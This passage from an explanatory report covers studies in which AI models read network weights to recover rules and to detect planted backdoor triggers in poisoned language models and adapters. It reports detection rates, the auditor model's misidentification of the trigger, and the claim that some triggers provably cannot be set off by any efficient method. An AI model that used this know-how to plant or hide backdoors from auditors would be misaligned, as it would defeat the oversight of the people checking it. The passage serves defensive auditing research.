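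Opus had no such help in Ahmed's tests. In the sessions Ahmed quotes, it wrote that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. On one network that distinguished cats from dogs, it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence for the class was strongest in the top row of the image and fell steadily towards the bottom, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. Across all 78 units, however, the evidence peaks in the second row.

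Opus could not realistically have traced the full computation by hand. Going by the layer sizes in Ahmed's prompt, classifying one satellite image takes about 2.9 million multiplications, and Opus's replies were limited to 128,000 tokens. Ahmed accepts that it may be impossible for any reader to do this within one reply. A computer does it in a fraction of a second, so the limit applies to readers without tools.

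Goworek and colleagues show that models with tools can work out how a simple network behaves from its weights. They gave Opus and Astra the Breakout network that Astra had written, in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Both models could analyse the weights with Python, but the researchers told them not to run the network. Each wrote a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, even without any information about the game. Opus also correctly guessed which inputs were the ball, its trail and the paddle.

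This is rule recovery in the full sense, but the network was close to a program because Astra had designed it as one. Ordinary training makes nearly every weight nonzero, so the experiment doesn't show that the same readers could recover a rule from a trained network of that size.

### Suspicious weights and unknown triggers

Reading weights would be most valuable for finding a rare trigger, because random testing will probably miss it. Kabra and colleagues retrained their reader for this purpose, teaching it to answer questions about a network's weights, such as whether some units were dead or one pathway was unusually strong. The training networks were healthy or had harmless defects, and none had a planted trigger. They then combined the reader's answers into a suspicion score and tested the score on 50 clean networks and 50 with a trigger.

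The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reader reached 0.93 on the simplest kind of trigger and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, some of them harder to detect. Its scores for the separate kinds in the mixture ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. A hand-designed statistic varied more, scoring 0.93 on its best kind and 0.45 on its worst.

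To catch 94% of the straightforward triggers, the reader had to flag 20% of the clean networks as well. If one network in 100 had such a trigger, then among 10,000 networks the reader would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 1,980, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their reader detects statistical signs that tend to accompany a trigger, not the mechanism. A flag gives the auditor a reason to investigate a network but doesn't show which input would activate the trigger.

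Results on larger models are less encouraging. According to Nusrat and Nusrat's summary, Takehi and colleagues trained one of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model to agree with its user, and Astra could not tell from the weights which copy it was. Ahmed adds that Astra succeeded when it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly each word draws on the others. Those patterns are activations, which can only be obtained by running the model.

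Takehi and colleagues did succeed with a larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. But the fault was already known, and its symptoms were obvious. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains that 93% of the unedited model's answers hit the length limit without reaching a conclusion, because the model kept repeating itself. Astra also ran the model 28 times while choosing the edit. It could not meaningfully improve the mathematics score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in this way.

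Goworek and colleagues tested a harder task, with a trigger and no way to run the model. They trained language models of 190 million parameters and poisoned some so that a keyword would make them write gibberish. They then gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and asked which was poisoned. Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it at the end. Random guessing would do at least as well as 7 of 10 about 17% of the time.

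Astra never identified the keyword, even in the ten successful attempts. It found that the values for a few tokens that almost never appear in ordinary text had changed during training in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and it mistook these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the changes came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. An auditor who typed in those tokens would probably have seen nothing unusual and might have cleared a poisoned model.

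When given adapters instead of whole models, Astra picked the malicious one from a pair in 23 of 32 trials. Random guessing would do at least this well only 1% of the time, though all the trials used the same four adapters. When the malicious behaviour depended on a keyword, Astra picked correctly in 13 of 32 trials at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than chance. It did not identify the keyword or the behaviour in any of these 64 keyword trials.

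All of these models are tiny by current standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the models Astra examined are thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. Goworek and colleagues deliberately withheld code in the poisoning tests, so better tools may still help a great deal. As for repairs, *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, concludes that models are not yet precise enough to correct a fault without causing serious damage elsewhere.

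According to research that Kabra and colleagues cite, some hidden triggers provably cannot be set off by any efficient method. The weights of a model with such a trigger might still look abnormal, so an auditor might have good reason to distrust the model but be unable to demonstrate what it does.
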